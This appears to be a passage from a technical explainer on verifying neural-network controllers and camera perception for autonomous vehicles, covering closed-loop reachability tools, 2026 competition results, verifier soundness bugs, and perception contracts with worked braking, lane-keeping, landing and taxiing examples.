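Many plants have no known usable invariant. For these, tools compute reachable sets as they do for a hand-written controller, but they must also bound the network's command at every step.

Suppose the car is between 40 and 41 m from the obstacle at exactly 20 m/s. Bound propagation gives a range of commands for this set of states, and after an allowance for worn brakes, the car slows at between 4 and 6 m/s². The equations of motion then put it between 38.02 and 39.03 m from the obstacle 0.1 s later, at a speed between 19.4 and 19.6 m/s. The tool feeds this new set of states to the network, obtains a new range of commands, and repeats the process until the car has stopped.

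The new box contains impossible states. A car at 38.02 m must have braked at 4 m/s², so its speed is 19.6 m/s, but the box also pairs that distance with 19.4 m/s. Such errors feed back into the next step and can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the lane centre, and at each step a lane-keeping controller moves it back by half its offset. After ten steps the true offset is below 1 mm. A tool that stores only intervals adds an offset between −1 and 1 m to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m as if the two were unrelated, so its range grows to ±1.5 m after one step and to about ±58 m after ten.

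The remedy is again to keep track of the inputs. If the tool records that the correction is −0.5 times the offset, give or take 0.1 m, then the new offset is half the old one, give or take 0.1 m. The range shrinks from ±1 m to ±0.6 m, then ±0.4 m, and settles near ±0.2 m. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, does something similar with polynomial zonotopes, which are sets whose coordinates are polynomials in shared parameters. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds from α,β-CROWN's method with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion.

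### Results for closed loops in 2026

The friendly competition on hybrid systems has a separate category for neural controllers, described by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems*. Four tools took on twelve benchmarks. The plants have between two and twelve state variables, and no network has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, the layers between input and output. CORA's results on six of the benchmarks give an impression of the range:

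| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | proved | 3.2 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | proved | 5.2 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 1 × 500 | proved | 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | proved | 33.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | undecided | 95.0 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | proved | 411.6 s |
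| Robot navigation, trained for verifiability | 4 | 2 × 64 | proved | 2.3 s |

The cruise control problem resembles the braking example. A car travels at about 30 m/s behind another that suddenly slows down, and it must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 s. All four tools proved that it does, the fastest in 0.12 s. But the proof covers only five seconds of driving and starting speeds that vary by at most 0.2 m/s. Covering every motorway speed would require many such proofs or a much larger range of starting conditions.

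A tool can fail when the set of starting states is larger. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach found no proof for the required range of ±0.4 in six of the variables, although its simulations looked fine, and succeeded only after the range was reduced to ±0.004. In the cart-pole problem, a cart balances a pole and its controller acts every 0.02 s, so ten seconds takes 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set.

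The spacecraft has only four state variables and simple equations of motion, yet no tool proved it safe. Its speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement. CORA's simulations stayed stable while its reachable set diverged, so an "undecided" result is weak evidence about the spacecraft itself. The tools settled essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become two to four times faster on several of them.

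Sometimes the tools find real faults, as they do in the VerticalCAS benchmark. VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system related to ACAS X, with nine small neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, one of them picks a new advisory based on the relative altitude, the climb rate and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. In the benchmark, another aircraft is about 130 ft below, and the vertical separation must stay above 100 ft for ten seconds. If the pilot responds to each advisory with a mid-range acceleration, the property holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and fails for 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. If the pilot always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, the property holds only at 19.5 ft/s. The aircraft are still at least 15 s apart horizontally, so a failure isn't yet a collision. Analyzing the nine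 networks alone would not reveal the failure, because the result also depends on the pilot and the motion of the aircraft. Tran and colleagues note more generally that requirements for such systems concern the states of the plant, whereas requirements for an isolated network concern its outputs.

Whether a controller meets its requirement also depends on how often it updates its command. In a single-pendulum benchmark, a network that meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 s fails when it is assumed to react continuously, which is the only kind of control the tool immrax can model.

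Proving an invariant avoids both the growing error and the time limit. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a second network serves as a safety certificate, as B = d − v²/2b does for the car. Its designers merged the certificate, controller and plant into one large network, so an ordinary network verifier can check the certificate's conditions over the entire bounded state space. The competition included 12 certificates, six valid and six invalid, for plants with two to six state variables. Three tools classified all 12 correctly.

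### Training a controller for verification

The two navigation controllers in the table are the same size, and both must steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal within six seconds. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first. The designers trained the first by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to its results at individual states. For the second, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the network according to its behavior over the whole set.

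The small example network suggests why this helps. The network y = 2 ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum as y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), but interval arithmetic directly gives its exact maximum, 2. Two equally safe networks can therefore differ greatly in how easily a tool can prove them safe, and training on sets favours networks whose bounds stay tight.

The other tools also did better with the second controller. CROWN-Reach needed 22 s for it and 135 s for the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. If a controller is small and its makers are free to retrain it, this is probably the easiest improvement to make.

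For image classifiers, however, the method reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained to keep their answer when every colour value in a small photograph changes slightly, on a scale of 0 to 255. When the training allowed for changes of up to 2, a network classified 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable and correct for 66%. With changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. A network that misclassifies 43% of its images is too inaccurate for use in a car, even if its other answers can be verified.

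### Verifying networks on their own

VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues organise, tests verifiers on networks without a plant. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. A correct answer, whether proof or counterexample, earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The six best tools were:

| Tool | Score | Questions settled | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
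| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 53% | 1 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when seven tools took part, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The shares partly reflect how many benchmarks each team entered. CORA has results in only 13, and its strength is closed loops. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, tries a coarse description of the output set first and refines it step by step, if necessary to the exact set. For networks too large for this, it offers a statistical method with a probabilistic guarantee.

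The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This AI-written verifier beat nearly all of its established competitors, which is another sign that such tools are becoming easier to produce. Its success also makes it more urgent to ask why anyone should trust a verifier's answer.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

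Most verifiers use exact real numbers, but the computer in the car rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1 from the first sum, but it gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the network's output can vary slightly for the same input.

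Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed with exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the output that the deployed hardware produces. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested certified properties that the deployed networks could violate.

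An honest developer would not build such a network, and ordinary rounding errors are tiny. For the braking car, an error of a millionth of a metre is negligible next to a margin of 0.67 m, and developers can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter claim. They need to take more care when a network picks the highest of several scores, as VerticalCAS does, because a tiny error can change the advisory.

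Analysing the actual program code would address the problem directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the usual file formats for networks hide number types and numerical optimisations. It also reports that general software verifiers, which analyse the code, scale poorly to large networks and have often produced wrong results.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore tests verifiers on networks trained to answer wrongly on a few chosen inputs and correctly almost everywhere else, so that the quick searches verifiers run first would miss the faults. Its 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *Stress-Testing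 Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* instead uses networks whose robustness is known by construction. It found another bug and several problems with numerical tolerances.

Tolerances had also made the competition's results ambiguous. For example, the claim that y ≤ 2 for the small network with inputs between −1 and 1 is true, but the input x₁ = 1.00001, x₂ = 0, just outside those limits, gives y = 2.00002. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by less than a fixed tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and a fixed reference program computes the output. If that output breaks the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the answer still earns its points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

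Penalties under these rules also cover invalid or missing counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's 94 penalties do not mean it produced 94 false proofs. The entrant Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to catch false proofs.

For a safety-critical controller, it seems reasonable to require that two independently written verifiers agree. A better solution would be a small proof-checking kernel like those in KeYmaera X and Lean. Most network verifiers have no such kernel, so users must trust the whole program, including its GPU code. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to have verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less whether a person or an AI wrote the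 verifier.

### Small pixel changes and the safety of the car

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks use images, and most of these test robustness, meaning that every image sufficiently close to a given one must get the same answer. High scores on them can therefore mislead readers about what tools can prove about a car's camera-based perception. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces interest in robustness to the discovery that invisible changes to a picture could make even very accurate networks fail. Robustness is also easy to specify, because it doesn't require a definition of the objects in the image, such as pedestrians.

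The tasks are much smaller than those of a real car:

- *Object detection.* The benchmark is based on YOLO, a well-known family of detectors, but replaces most of the network with a much smaller one and reduces the image to 52 by 52 pixels. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than 200 times as many. α,β-CROWN settled 66 of 72 questions.
- *Vision transformers.* These networks have two or three layers and classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. Each colour value may change by one step out of 255, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose an unsound verifier.
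- *Camera movement.* Here the camera shifts by about 0.00001 m or turns by about 0.00025 degrees, and the best tools settled 99 of 100 questions. The braking car moves 2 m between two images, which is 200,000 times as far.
- *Traffic signs.* α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases. No tool proved a single network robust.

α,β-CROWN's success depends heavily on how much the image is allowed to change, as well as on the size of the network. It also settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of them allowed changes to every colour value in the image. Fog or low sun can change most of an image's colour values by dozens of steps, far outside the region that a typical robustness proof covers.

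Even a perfect robustness proof would not show that the car is safe. In the earlier case, the obstacle is 31 m away and the estimate is 5 m too long. If a verifier proves that changing each colour value by up to one step moves this estimate by at most 0.1 m, every nearby image still gives at least 35.9 m. This is above the braking threshold of 35.3 m, so the car does not brake and may crash.

A network can also fail the robustness test without endangering anyone. If an invisible change moves the estimate from 50 to 45 m, the car holds its speed in both cases. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) describes a related problem with classifiers, where a verifier may report a counterexample that a domain expert would not consider an error. The braking proof needs a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true distance, which a robustness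 proof does not supply.

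## Specifying how wrong perception may be: perception contracts

The braking proof needs a limit on how far the estimated distance can exceed the true one, and nobody can derive that limit from the network itself. A practical alternative is to choose the limit first and prove that the car is safe as long as the estimates stay within it. Engineers then collect evidence that the estimates do, without proving anything about the camera or the network.

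Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares relying on a perception contract to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit, without knowing how the device works.

### How much error the braking car tolerates

At 20 m/s, with brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 s, the car must brake at every true distance up to v²/12 + 0.1v = 35.3 m. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the *estimated* distance is below 40 m and otherwise holds the speed. If the true distance is 35.3 m or less and the estimate is less than 4.7 m too long, the estimate is below 40 m and the car brakes as required. The controller therefore tolerates overestimates of up to about 4.7 m. Underestimates can't cause a collision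 with the obstacle, because they only make the car brake earlier.

A slightly larger error can cause a collision. Suppose the camera takes images at 59.2 m, 57.2 m and so on from the obstacle, and overestimates each distance by 5 m. At 35.2 m the estimate is 40.2 m, so the car holds its speed. At the next image the car is 33.2 m away but needs 33.3 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 1.3 m/s (5 km/h).

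This tolerance makes the car stop earlier than it needs to. With exact estimates, the car now starts to brake at 38 m, and a car with good brakes stops 13 m short of the obstacle. Raising the threshold to 45 m would increase the tolerance to 9.7 m but make the car stop even earlier. Driving more slowly is more effective. At 18 m/s the car does not need to brake until 28.8 m, so the 40 m threshold tolerates an overestimate of 11.2 m.

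### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract is a map M that assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. For the car, M(x) could contain every estimate that exceeds the true distance by less than 4.67 m. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance.* In every relevant state x and every environment e in the operating domain, the real estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
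- *Correctness.* The system is safe even if the controller receives the most unfavourable estimate in M(x) at every step.

If engineers already have an invariant R, correctness simply means that for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R. Miao and colleagues use this form. Safety then follows by induction. The car starts in R, and by conformance its first estimate lies in M(x), so by correctness its next state is in R. The same argument applies to every later step.

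Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove a version for reachable sets in *Refining Perception Contracts*. It requires conformance in all states that the real system can reach. They point out that a very crude estimate of these states is enough at this stage. For the car, one could take all distances up to 60 m and all speeds up to 20 m/s. The requirement is therefore not circular, even though engineers want the contract in order to find out which states the system can reach.

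Verifying a system with a perception contract is a case of assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies a system one part at a time. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) puts the controller and plant in one part and the camera and network in the other. If the controller and plant guarantee safety under an assumption A about perception, and the camera and network satisfy A, then the whole system is safe.

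Engineers can prove correctness with the methods used for hand-written controllers, because the plant, the controller and M are all explicit. Conformance depends on the camera, the network and the weather, so they can only test it, which makes the overall guarantee semi-formal.

Where engineers split the system in two also matters. In the doctoral thesis *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) compares splitting it between the camera and the network with splitting it after the network. The two halves exchange whole images in the first case, but only a few numbers with a clear physical meaning in the second. For the braking car, the only number is a distance.

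### A weaker contract that is easier to meet

The 4.7 m limit is stricter than it needs to be. If the obstacle is 60 m away and the network returns 70 m, the estimate breaks the limit, but the car should hold its speed in either case. What matters is that the car brakes when it must. This gives a different contract:

*Whenever the true distance is v²/12 + 0.1v or less, the estimate must be below 40 m.*

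In all other states, any estimate will do. The table compares the two contracts.

| True distance | Speed | Estimate under the 4.7 m limit | Estimate under the weaker contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m/s | below 64.7 m | any |
| 36 m | 20 m/s | below 40.7 m | any |
| 35 m | 20 m/s | below 39.7 m | below 40 m |
| 20 m | 15 m/s | below 24.7 m | below 40 m |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | below 14.7 m | any |

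Every network that keeps within the 4.7 m limit also satisfies the weaker contract, but the reverse does not hold. Under the weaker contract, a network may miss the obstacle entirely at 50 m, where the obstacle covers few pixels, and at 20 m the network may be wrong by almost 20 m. The requirement is tight only around 35 m, so developers should concentrate their training and test images there.

The proof of correctness has two cases. If the true distance is greater than v²/12 + 0.1v, either command keeps the car inside the invariant d > v²/12. Otherwise, the contract ensures that the car brakes, which also keeps it inside. No weaker contract of the same kind exists for this controller and this invariant, because a car with the weakest permitted brakes would leave the invariant within 0.1 s if it held its speed at a distance of 35.3 m or less.

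Mitra and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A uniform error bound works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. A contract can instead depend on the state in almost any way that a formula or decision tree can express.

Neither contract limits false alarms. A network that always returns 0 m satisfies both, but the car never reaches its destination. To rule this out, engineers could also require the estimate to be at least 40 m whenever the true distance is above 50 m.

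### Building a contract from the safety requirement: lane keeping

The contract for the braking car follows from simple algebra, but with several state variables and a biased network, engineers need a systematic method. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) develops one for a simulated electric car that follows a lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and the software uses them to calculate the car's offset from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The study covers offsets of up to 1.2 m and angles of up to 15° on either side, divided into 40 to 160 cells.

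For each cell, a linear regression fitted to at least 300 images predicts the network's average estimate from the true values. This prediction is the centre of the allowed set, so the contract accounts for the network's bias. A solver then searches for the estimate nearest to the centre that would make the controller steer the car out of its invariant. The distance to this estimate, less a small margin for numerical error, is the radius of the allowed set.

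The same calculation for the braking car is one-dimensional. If the network's estimates at 35.3 m are 1 m too long on average, the centre is 36.3 m. The nearest dangerous estimate is 40 m, so the radius is just under 3.7 m.

Contracts built this way are correct by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to confirm correctness for the controller's code. They then measured how often LaneNet's estimates fell inside the allowed sets, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, the share exceeded 90% in several cells and rose further when they tested only on two-lane roads, but it was close to zero in a band of other cells.

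The problem came from the invariant, which required that the car's tracking error, a combination of offset and angle, never increase from one step to the next. A perfectly centred and aligned car has no error, so the slightest misreading increases it, and the set of allowed readings shrinks to almost nothing. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because a car in the middle of its lane is in little danger. But the theorem's condition applies in these states too, and a good controller keeps the car in them most of the time. A usable guarantee would need an invariant that permits small tracking errors near the centre.

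They found the same pattern with a robot that drives between rows of crops with only 0.228 m of room on either side. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) also synthesised contracts for a lane-tracking vehicle and a crop-row robot, and report that these generalised well to images collected while the systems were running. According to Mitra and colleagues, both methods solve an optimisation problem that maximises conformance on the collected data while always satisfying correctness.

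### Searching for safe light conditions: automated landing

Li and colleagues fit a contract to the perception module's observed errors, then check whether the system is safe under it. If it isn't, they narrow the operating domain. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that starts its approach more than 2 km from the touchdown point, about 120 m above the ground, and descends at 3°. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abort the landing.

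The environment has two parameters: the brightness of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun. The search runs as follows:

1. Sample states and light conditions, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, here at least 90%.
2. Compute all states that the aircraft can reach if perception returns any estimate in the contract.
3. If these states all lie inside the boxes, accept the light conditions as safe under the contract.
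4. If at some moment they all lie outside, report a counterexample.
5. In the remaining case, divide the starting states into smaller sets, remove light conditions with large errors, and repeat.

Li and colleagues prove that the search always ends if the system is safe or unsafe by some margin and the contract converges to the true estimates as the range of conditions shrinks.

After 12 rounds, the search had found an irregularly shaped set of light conditions in which the landing is safe under the contract. The search removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6, but kept some between 0.4 and 0.6 because a sun at 14° to 23° made up for the missing light. It also removed conditions with the same sun angles and nearly normal ambient light, because glare hid the key points. An engineer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would probably have missed both effects.

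Simulations with the real perception software agreed with the result. All 30 landings inside the safe set stayed within the boxes, and eight of ten landings outside it did not. When the range of starting heights was widened from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the search returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from there violated the requirement.

However, the contract contained only 92.4% of the 40,000 estimates used to build it and 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates from the 30 safe landings. About 410 of the landing estimates, or 14 per landing, fell outside it, whereas the theorem allows none. The landings succeeded anyway, probably because an aircraft responds slowly and one bad estimate among many good ones hardly changes its path. Thirty successes can't show that landings will always succeed despite such violations, since they are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

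The gap was wider for a drone that flies through a sequence of gates. Li and colleagues had to set the conformance target at 70% because the drone's perception is so sensitive. After 23 rounds that varied fog and light, all 20 test flights inside the safe set succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. More than a quarter of the estimates fell outside the contract, so it barely serves as a specification, but it still separated good conditions from bad ones well.

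In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extended the search from safety to stability. Their contracts ensure that a measure of the aircraft's deviation from its intended path keeps falling, and they tested the method on both simulated and Google Earth images. In *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a contract for a quadcopter's vision system that works in the opposite direction, mapping each estimate to a set that very probably contains the true value. A controller can use this set in flight, for instance to land the quadcopter on a pad.

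### Computing the weakest assumption: taxiing

The contracts so far constrain each estimate separately, which can still be too strict. If the car keeps braking once it has started, it needs only one estimate below 40 m before it comes within 33.3 m of the obstacle. The camera takes 13 or 14 images on the way there, and the network may be wrong in all but one of them. A contract that allows this has to constrain sequences of estimates.

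Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such assumptions automatically, without using the network or any images. Their example is the taxiing aircraft with its perception network, TaxiNet. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and keep its heading within 35° of it. They divide the offset into three ranges (left, centre, right) and the heading into three (left, straight, right), which gives nine possible states and nine possible estimates.

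The analysis first checks that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception, and then lets perception return any estimate at any time. Working backwards from the unsafe states, a program marks each situation in which an accident is unavoidable and forbids the estimates that lead to it. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. The system is safe with a given perception module if and only if the module satisfies this assumption, so any stricter specification would reject some safe modules.

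From this, a second program derives rules for individual images. One of them concerns an aircraft that is on the right of the taxiway and also heading right, so it has to turn left at once. Three of the nine estimates make the controller do that:

- right of the centre line, heading right (the true state)
- right of the centre line, heading straight
- on the centre line, heading right

The rule accepts all three, though two are wrong, and forbids the other six. Boeing, the project's industrial partner, was using these rules to help work out requirements for the network.

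The assumptions are fairly small. A version that refers only to the estimates has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 ranges for the offset instead of three, the program took 82 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model. The method needs a finite model, which is coarse for a moving aircraft. With three ranges for the offset, the model cannot distinguish 3 m from 7 m.

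Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption. Using TaxiNet's error frequencies on 11,108 images, they estimated the probability that a run would violate the version that refers only to estimates at least once. This probability approached 1 as the run became longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Any constant risk per step eventually has this effect. This version is also stricter than necessary because it doesn't refer to the aircraft's actual position, so it has to rule out every sequence of estimates that *could* be dangerous.

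### When perception breaks the contract

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, object that contracts cannot quantify safety if perception doesn't meet them. They replace the set of allowed estimates with a table of probabilities, as in the probabilistic models of taxiing described earlier, but make a separate table for each environment. TaxiNet, for example, classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A scenario is a fixed number of steps, here 20, in one environment. For each scenario, a program calculates once how likely the aircraft is to fail from each starting state, and which state it is likely to end up in if it doesn't fail. Engineers can then chain scenarios together without analysing the whole sequence from scratch.

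When the aircraft was very likely to start on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, the worst-case probability of failure was 3% across two bright scenarios and 55% across two dark ones. A single table for all images gave 31%, which greatly overstates the risk on a sunny day and greatly understates it at dusk.

Given a maximum acceptable probability of failure, the method can also compute the weakest condition on where the aircraft starts that keeps the probability within that limit. Engineers can use this condition to decide from which positions they may let the system take over. Păsăreanu and colleagues put their weakest condition on perception, which is fixed here.

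Nobody knows in advance how often the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for arbitrary sequences. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's starting position has two properties. Under this condition, each type of scenario fails with probability at most ε, and an aircraft that gets through a scenario satisfies the condition again at the end. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

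1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright scenarios alone, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten scenarios. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, they found ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% after two scenarios. They advise against taking such figures literally because the underlying models are highly simplified.

Comparing conditions is more informative. For a model racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner, the worst-case probability of failure was 7% over four right-hand bends and 34% over four left-hand bends. A developer could restrict the car to tracks without left-hand bends until its perception improves.

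Separate tables remove one common cause of repeated errors, the light, but the model still treats the errors within a scenario as independent.

### Can a finite sample support conformance?

A network conforms to its contract only if it meets the contract on every image the camera will take in the operating domain, but the evidence for conformance is a finite sample. Suppose testers show the braking car's network 10,000 images of obstacles less than 35.3 m away, and every estimate is below 40 m. If none of those images shows a white lorry against a bright sky, the test provides little evidence of how the network handles one. A single type of obstacle that the network overlooks is enough to cause a crash, because the network will repeat the error in every image as the car approaches.

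The measured share of estimates that satisfy a contract depends on how testers choose the sample. The landing contract held for 92.4% of estimates when Li and colleagues sampled the whole range of states and light conditions, and for 98.6% when they sampled along simulated landings. For the racing drone, the figures were 72.4% and 93.6%. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading such a share as a probability of safety, because that would require knowing how often each state and environment occurs in real use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results make sense only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the sample.

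Proponents of perception contracts accept that how well perception meets its contract has to be measured rather than proved. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect complete formal verification of perception to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. Hsieh's thesis therefore defends the compromise of proving everything else and estimating by sampling, as precisely as necessary, how often perception departs from its contract. Sayan Mitra, who leads the Illinois group behind much of this work, told Quanta Magazine that the group can give a statistical guarantee of the extent to which a given network meets its bounds.

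The alternative, testing the whole car, also relies on a finite sample, usually a much larger one. Hsieh cites an estimate that checking whether autonomous cars match the fatality rate of human drivers would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. With a contract, every labelled image is a test with a clear pass or fail, so testers can find a dangerous error without waiting for a crash. They can also choose hard cases, such as obstacles 30 to 35 m away in fog. If developers retrain the network, they must repeat the conformance tests, but the proof of correctness remains valid.

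These are good reasons to prefer a contract to road tests alone, but the objection remains, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise only for the conditions sampled. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, worked with Mitra's group on landing and still named the uncertainty in their own estimates as one of the biggest challenges. He told Quanta Magazine that most errors happen where people think they know what they are doing.

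## Modelling the camera and the scene so that the vision network can be verified

Engineers have no formula that turns the true distance into pixels, so they can only test conformance. Several research groups have tried to supply one by replacing the real scene with a mathematical model that produces an image for every state. They then verify the whole loop, including the network.

### A pinhole camera written as a neural network

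The simplest model is the pinhole camera, in which light passes through a single point onto a flat grid of pixels. The size of an object in the image is its real size times the focal length, divided by its distance. Suppose the stopped obstacle is a dark wall, 1.5 m high and wider than the camera's field of view. The camera is level with the wall's lower edge, and its focal length is 1,000 pixel widths. At a distance of d metres, the wall covers 1,500/d rows of pixels, rounded down, which is 25 rows at 60 m and 42 at 35.3 m.

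*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this geometry to an aircraft approaching a runway. The images have 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, and show only the two edges of the runway. A controller with two layers of 128 units, trained to imitate example landings, turns each image directly into a pitch command.

A network verifier can handle the camera if the camera is also modelled as a network of ReLU units. These units can add and compare but cannot divide by a distance, so the method describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. For the wall, this would mean using 1,500/d instead of d. The network then checks for each pixel whether the runway edge crosses one of its four sides, which takes 68 ReLU units per pixel. The camera network has 17,408 units per runway edge, and all its weights come from geometry, not training. Joining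 it to the controller gives a single network that maps the aircraft's state to the command.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 cubes. They calculated how much the command may vary across each cube before the aircraft could enter a forbidden region within 20 steps (two seconds). This calculation took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each tolerance they tried. A network verifier then checked whether the controller stays within the tolerance, at an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, checking all the cubes takes about three and a half days. They report that the controller is safe.

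The model does not include noise, and it needs more units as the number of pixels grows. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels would need about 41 million units for each runway edge.

Pinhole geometry also works for other flat objects of known shape. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula that maps a flat traffic sign onto the image plane. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses a pinhole model to obtain a certified estimate of the camera's position and orientation from a black-and-white image of a known target. In the wall example, if the image shows 42 dark rows, the car must be between 34.9 and 35.7 m away.

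### Regions where the image stays the same

That range of distances is also useful for verification. At 20 m/s the car has to brake at every distance between 33.3 and 35.3 m, and these distances produce only three images, with 42, 43 and 44 dark rows. Running the network on those three images settles whether the car brakes in time. This works for a network of any size because it doesn't require analysing the inside of the network.

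In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues define an image-invariant region as a set of positions from which the camera produces the same image. Their test system is a drone that follows a road through an artificial scene made of coloured triangles, as in a computer game. Their verification program splits the drone's starting region into image-invariant regions and runs the network once for each. It then moves each region according to the resulting command and splits the moved regions again. The drone is safe if every region reaches the target without touching a triangle.

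The difficulty is the number of regions, because a region ends wherever a corner of any triangle crosses into another pixel. Mitra and colleagues report that the method, even with an approximation to speed it up, took about an hour for the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A detailed computer model of one parked car can have more edges than that. The method also treats the drone as a point and assumes that its camera always faces the same way.

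In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues use a single "interval image" to cover every image from a region, instead of listing them all. It stores a range of colours for each pixel. For example, if the car is between 34 and 36 m from the wall, the lowest 41 rows are dark, the next three may be dark or light, and the rest are light. The interval image also includes impossible pictures, such as one with a light stripe through the wall, so the method may report a collision that can't happen.

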